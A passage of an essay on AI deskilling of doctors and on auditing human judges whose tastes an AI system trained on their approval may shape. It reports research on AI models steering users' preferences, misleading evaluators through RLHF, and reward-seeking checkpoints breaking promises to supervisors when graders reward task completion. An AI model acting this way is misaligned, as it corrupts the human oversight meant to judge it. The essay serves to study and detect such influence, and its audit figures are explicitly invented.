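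A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. These results are consistent with a drop of up to about 24 per cent in the odds of finding such a polyp, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

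The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the software. Afterwards it was 36.3 per cent, but some of them did few examinations in that period, and adjusting for differences between patients left no sign that they had kept any of the gain. They had apparently found more polyps with the software's help without learning to find more on their own.

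Learning with AI from the start may have a different effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with the software later performed better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it. But the study compared only six doctors in total, so one or two unusually able trainees could account for the difference.

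## Auditing judges an AI system has shaped

A company that trains a story-writing system on editors' ratings has no independent way to check those ratings, whereas a hospital can check its doctors' findings in a laboratory. If the average rating rises over a year, the stories may have improved, the editors may have learned to see more in them, or the editors may have become easier to please, and the company can't tell which from the average alone.

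### Why approval can rise

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In its simplest example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the first theory, so the assistant loses 100 points, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later theory earns 100 points. If each theory is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the assistant's total is positive from the third theory onward. Training that rewards the highest total over a long period would therefore favour converting Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

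Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers could fit a case where the influence seems desirable. If the assistant had played Bob string quartets, he might have disliked the first and loved the rest because he had learned to hear what was in them. Someone looking only at the points could not tell this case from the one with the conspiracy theories.

Judges' tastes can also drift without any planning by the system. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a generator that trains on the outputs users pick, while users' preferences move toward what it currently produces. If the generator trains only on these outputs, one with a large enough early lead takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. Almost any output could take over, given the right start, and it need not be the best, because the model includes no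 measure of quality.

When a task has correct answers, researchers can see whether approval rises without a matching rise in quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training on human approval raised approval but not necessarily correctness, and that evaluators accepted more wrong answers afterwards.

More recent evidence suggests that training can teach a model to aim at approval itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of each saved version on invented documents. Some implied that the grader rewarded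 finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others implied the reverse.

The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The graders were automated, so this is only indirect evidence about human panels. But a model that follows its grader this closely might well follow a panel of editors as their taste changed.

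### Separating the work from the judges

The audit starts before the editors have used the system. They score a set of passages, some written by the system and some by other authors, and the auditor stores the passages and scores. Months later, the editors score the same passages again, mixed in with new ones. Because the old passages are the same, a clear shift in their average score means the editors have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses the same reasoning to tell whether an AI judge or the product it monitors has changed.

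NAEP, the US national school assessment, has an official version of this step called trend scoring, in which current scorers mark answers that earlier scorers have already marked. NCES, the agency in charge, limits how far the rate of exact agreement may depart from the earlier rate. For the more complex questions, for example, the limit is 10 per cent.

An audit set needs many passages. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds. One human-written idea appeared in both rounds, though the scientists did not know that any idea would return. Between rounds, the researchers tuned the system to the first ratings. The AI ideas then scored 0.29 points higher out of 10, but the unchanged human idea rose by 0.44. Subtracting the change in each scientist's rating of the human idea removed the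 apparent improvement.

Even that drift was uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 1.01. An individual scientist's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points to stand out from noise. With twenty repeated items per judge, a change of about 1 point in the judge's average would be enough, if the errors are independent.

The auditor also needs a randomly chosen comparison group of editors who work without the system and see its output only in the tests. Their scores show how far standards would have moved anyway, perhaps because of fashion or growing familiarity with the test. Some movement is likely. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), models trained on some people's earlier choices got worse at predicting those people's later choices in three of four settings. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the AI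 to how they would have developed without it.

Researchers have randomised exposure to AI on a large scale. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran trials with 3,534 people, varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with them. Over four weeks, how much people wanted to continue diverged from how much they enjoyed the conversations, so an auditor should not treat heavy use as approval. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people talked to an AI daily for a month on randomly assigned kinds of topic.

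A third group could spend the same hours reading stories by human writers, in case the exposed editors change simply because they read more. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly suggests that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no help.

With these scores, the auditor can divide a rise in approval into two parts. If the comparison group rates the system's new stories above its old ones, the stories have improved by that group's standards. If only the exposed editors rate the old stories higher than before, the system has changed the editors.

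Rising standards among judges can also offset improvements in AI systems. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and can reject both. Visitors rejected both answers in 19.4 per cent of votes in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024. Yet the models had improved enough that a typical one from the final month would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical one from the first. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters also became harsher.

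Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether voters raised their standards or examined answers more closely. Voters who noticed more flaws would have become more perceptive, but voters who had merely got used to better answers might not have. Distinguishing the two requires testing the voters themselves.

### Testing what the judges have learned

The auditor first repeats some passages within a day without telling the editors. These blind replicates show how much an editor's scores for the same passage vary, and the CWS index compares that variation with the spread of scores across different passages. Short passages are best because they are harder to recognise. An editor who applies a prejudice consistently will still pass this test.

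The next test is to hide the sources, then show some editors true labels and others swapped ones. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used this design with 556 people, who chose which of two passages better matched a named literary style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other was by GPT-4. People chose the AI passage 55.3 per cent of the time without labels, 47.8 per cent with correct labels and 61.5 per cent with swapped ones. The passages were the same in each case, so the labels account for the 13.7-point difference between the last two figures. The same labels moved AI judges' choices by 34.3 points, so using AI judges instead of people would not have solved the problem.

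*Know Your Author* (2026), however, found no reliable difference in how readers rated short stories labelled as human, as AI or not at all. The auditor therefore has to measure the label's effect on both exposed and unexposed editors. If the system's name raises scores more among the exposed editors, some of their new approval depends on the name.

Editors can still guess a work's source when the labels are hidden. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and were asked for their favourite. People tended to believe that their favourite was human-made, even when an AI had generated it. They may have liked a picture because they thought a person made it, or thought a person made it because they liked it. An auditor should therefore record each editor's guess about the source, but only after the editor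 has given a score.

To test discrimination, the auditor uses unfamiliar passages by little-known writers and other AI systems. An assistant adds a fault to a copy of each passage, such as a contradiction or a slip in point of view, and the editors try to pick the faulty version. Editors who have learned only one system's habits may get better at spotting faults in that system's stories but not in other work. It is a bad sign if they get worse on other work, but not if they simply fail to improve, since even good training is often narrow.

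Finally, the auditor alters the features that the editors give as reasons for their verdicts, and adds the system's mannerisms to other people's stories. Good prose and the system's habits usually appear together in the stories the exposed editors read, so the auditor has to separate them, as in Højmark's experiment, to find out which one the judgments depend on.

### An invented audit

The publisher and all the figures in this example are invented. A publisher randomly divides 80 editors into two groups of 40. One group spends six months working with a story-writing system that trains on their approval, and the other works without it. The table gives stability and agreement as correlations.

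| Measure | Exposed editors, before and after | Comparison editors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the system's current stories, out of 10 | 6.0, 7.4 | 6.0, 6.5 |
| Score for its original stories | 6.0, 6.9 | 6.0, 6.0 |
| Stability | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.51 |
| Agreement | 0.30, 0.42 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Correct choices on planted faults, system's stories | 70%, 78% | 70%, 70% |
| Correct choices on planted faults, unfamiliar work | 70%, 61% | 70%, 70% |
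| Points gained when other writers' work has the system's mannerisms | 0.0, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.0 |

The company behind the system sees only that approval has risen by 1.4 points. The comparison group's scores suggest that better stories account for 0.5 points of this rise. The other 0.9 comes from a change in the exposed editors, who now score the original stories 0.9 points higher than they did before.

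The editors have become steadier and agree more, which at first suggests cultivation. Suppose the auditor begins with even odds that the extra 0.9 points come mainly from what the editors have learned to perceive rather than from conditioning. Suppose also that stability would rise in 80 of 100 cultivated panels and 40 of 100 conditioned ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the probability of cultivation from 50 to 67 per cent. If the same figures hold for agreement, multiplying the two ratios gives 4 and a probability of 80 per cent.

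That multiplication counts the same evidence twice, because steadier editors also agree more closely. As in the earlier variance example, dividing agreement by stability gives the share of their settled opinions that the editors have in common. This share was 60 per cent both before the exposure (0.30/0.50) and after it (0.42/0.70), so the rise in stability accounts for the whole rise in agreement.

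The auditor needs to know how often the two rises occur together. If both occur in 72 of 100 cultivated panels and 34 of 100 conditioned ones, their joint likelihood ratio is 72/34, or about 2.1. The agreement result then raises the probability that the panel is cultivated by only about one percentage point.

The unfamiliar passages change the conclusion. If each editor judges 50 pairs in each round and the answers are independent, chance would seldom make the two groups' changes differ by more than about 4 percentage points, and here they differ by 9. Suppose that, among panels with the earlier results, 10% of cultivated panels and 40% of conditioned ones would show such a fall. Suppose also that, among panels with all the results so far, 20% of cultivated panels and 60% of conditioned ones would reward the added mannerisms.

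| Result | Likelihood ratio, given the earlier results | Probability of cultivation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 50% |
| Stability rises | 2 | 67% |
| Agreement rises | 1.06 | 68% |
| Discrimination on unfamiliar work falls | 0.25 | 35% |
| The system's mannerisms raise scores for other work | 0.33 | 15% |

An auditor who treated agreement as independent would have reached a final probability of 25 per cent. Nobody has audited enough panels to know the real frequencies, so the calculation is worth repeating with other assumptions. For example, if the fall in discrimination had a ratio of 0.5, the final probability would be 26 per cent.

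The exposed editors have still learned something, because they find more faults in the system's own stories. Their attention may have shifted toward the mistakes the system usually makes. The company could reasonably ask them to check the system's next draft, but should ask someone else whether the system writes better than other authors.

### Objections to the audit

A company could train its system to produce the markers of cultivated taste in judges. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Stability and agreement would be easy targets. If the system persuaded every editor to score stories by their opening lines, the editors' scores would soon be stable and similar.

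Selecting judges can create agreement even when it is done honestly. *Sensory Profile and Preliminary Acceptability of Fructose Syrup Produced from Yacon Extract* describes a tasting panel that organisers cut from 38 candidates to 12, partly by keeping those closest to the group's consensus. Agreement among the 12 is weak evidence about the syrup, because the organisers had already removed anyone who disagreed too much.

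An auditor can make gaming harder by keeping the results out of training, having outsiders prepare the passages, and replacing the passages after use. The auditor can also give most weight to scores for finding faults planted in many kinds of unfamiliar work, because a system could hardly raise those scores without teaching the editors to read more closely. The audit would still need the altered passages, because an editor might notice more faults without caring about them.

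Judges unexposed to AI are also becoming scarce. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI daily. Recruiting people who are new to a particular system doesn't solve this. On Chatbot Arena, people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so they probably brought higher standards with them.

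The audit does not need judges whom no AI has influenced, as long as the two groups differ in their exposure to the system in question. A company can arrange this most easily before release, by giving the system to some editors six months earlier than others. But the comparison will miss any effect that other AI systems have already had on both groups. In *Tailored to you*, people in every experimental group came to see their chatbot as more competent over successive sessions, a change that comparing the groups with each other would not have revealed. Publishers and AI companies therefore have a reason to record baseline scores now, even if they plan no audit.

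The comparison group may itself have a conditioned taste. Haverals and Martin's readers favoured whatever carried a human author's name, and editors who have never used AI may have absorbed the fashions of one publishing house. The audit uses their scores only to estimate what would have happened without the system, not as a standard of correctness, and a shared prejudice that stays constant cancels out when the auditor compares changes. The planted faults do not depend on the group's taste, but the 0.5-point improvement in the invented stories does, so the publisher should check whether editors with a different background also find the new stories better.

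The same difficulty affects attempts to stabilise the system. In Wei's model, mixing enough outside data into the training makes the system and its users reach the same final state wherever they began. This prevents an early lead from deciding the outcome, but it gives whoever chooses the outside data a strong influence over everyone's taste.

The hardest case to audit is a new art form that deserves to overturn the old standards. Readers who know only rhymed verse might think free verse careless, and an audit that penalised every departure from their first scores would mark them down for learning to appreciate it. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar danger, reward lock-in, in which a system keeps serving the preferences a person had at the start. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is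 too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* discusses limiting how far or how fast a system may shift preferences, but such a limit could restrain systems that teach people well as well as those that flatter them.

The audit should therefore let the editors' verdicts change, but it should examine what the new verdicts depend on. Editors who have learned to appreciate a new form should be able to tell its good examples from damaged copies, including examples by makers they don't know. Their reasons should predict how they respond when someone alters the work. They may stop minding something they used to consider a fault, such as a missing rhyme, but they should still be able to notice it.

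If only the AI system has produced work in the new form, the auditor can't yet tell whether the editors have learned the form or only the system's version of it. The publisher could commission other writers and AI systems to attempt the form, then test the editors on the results.
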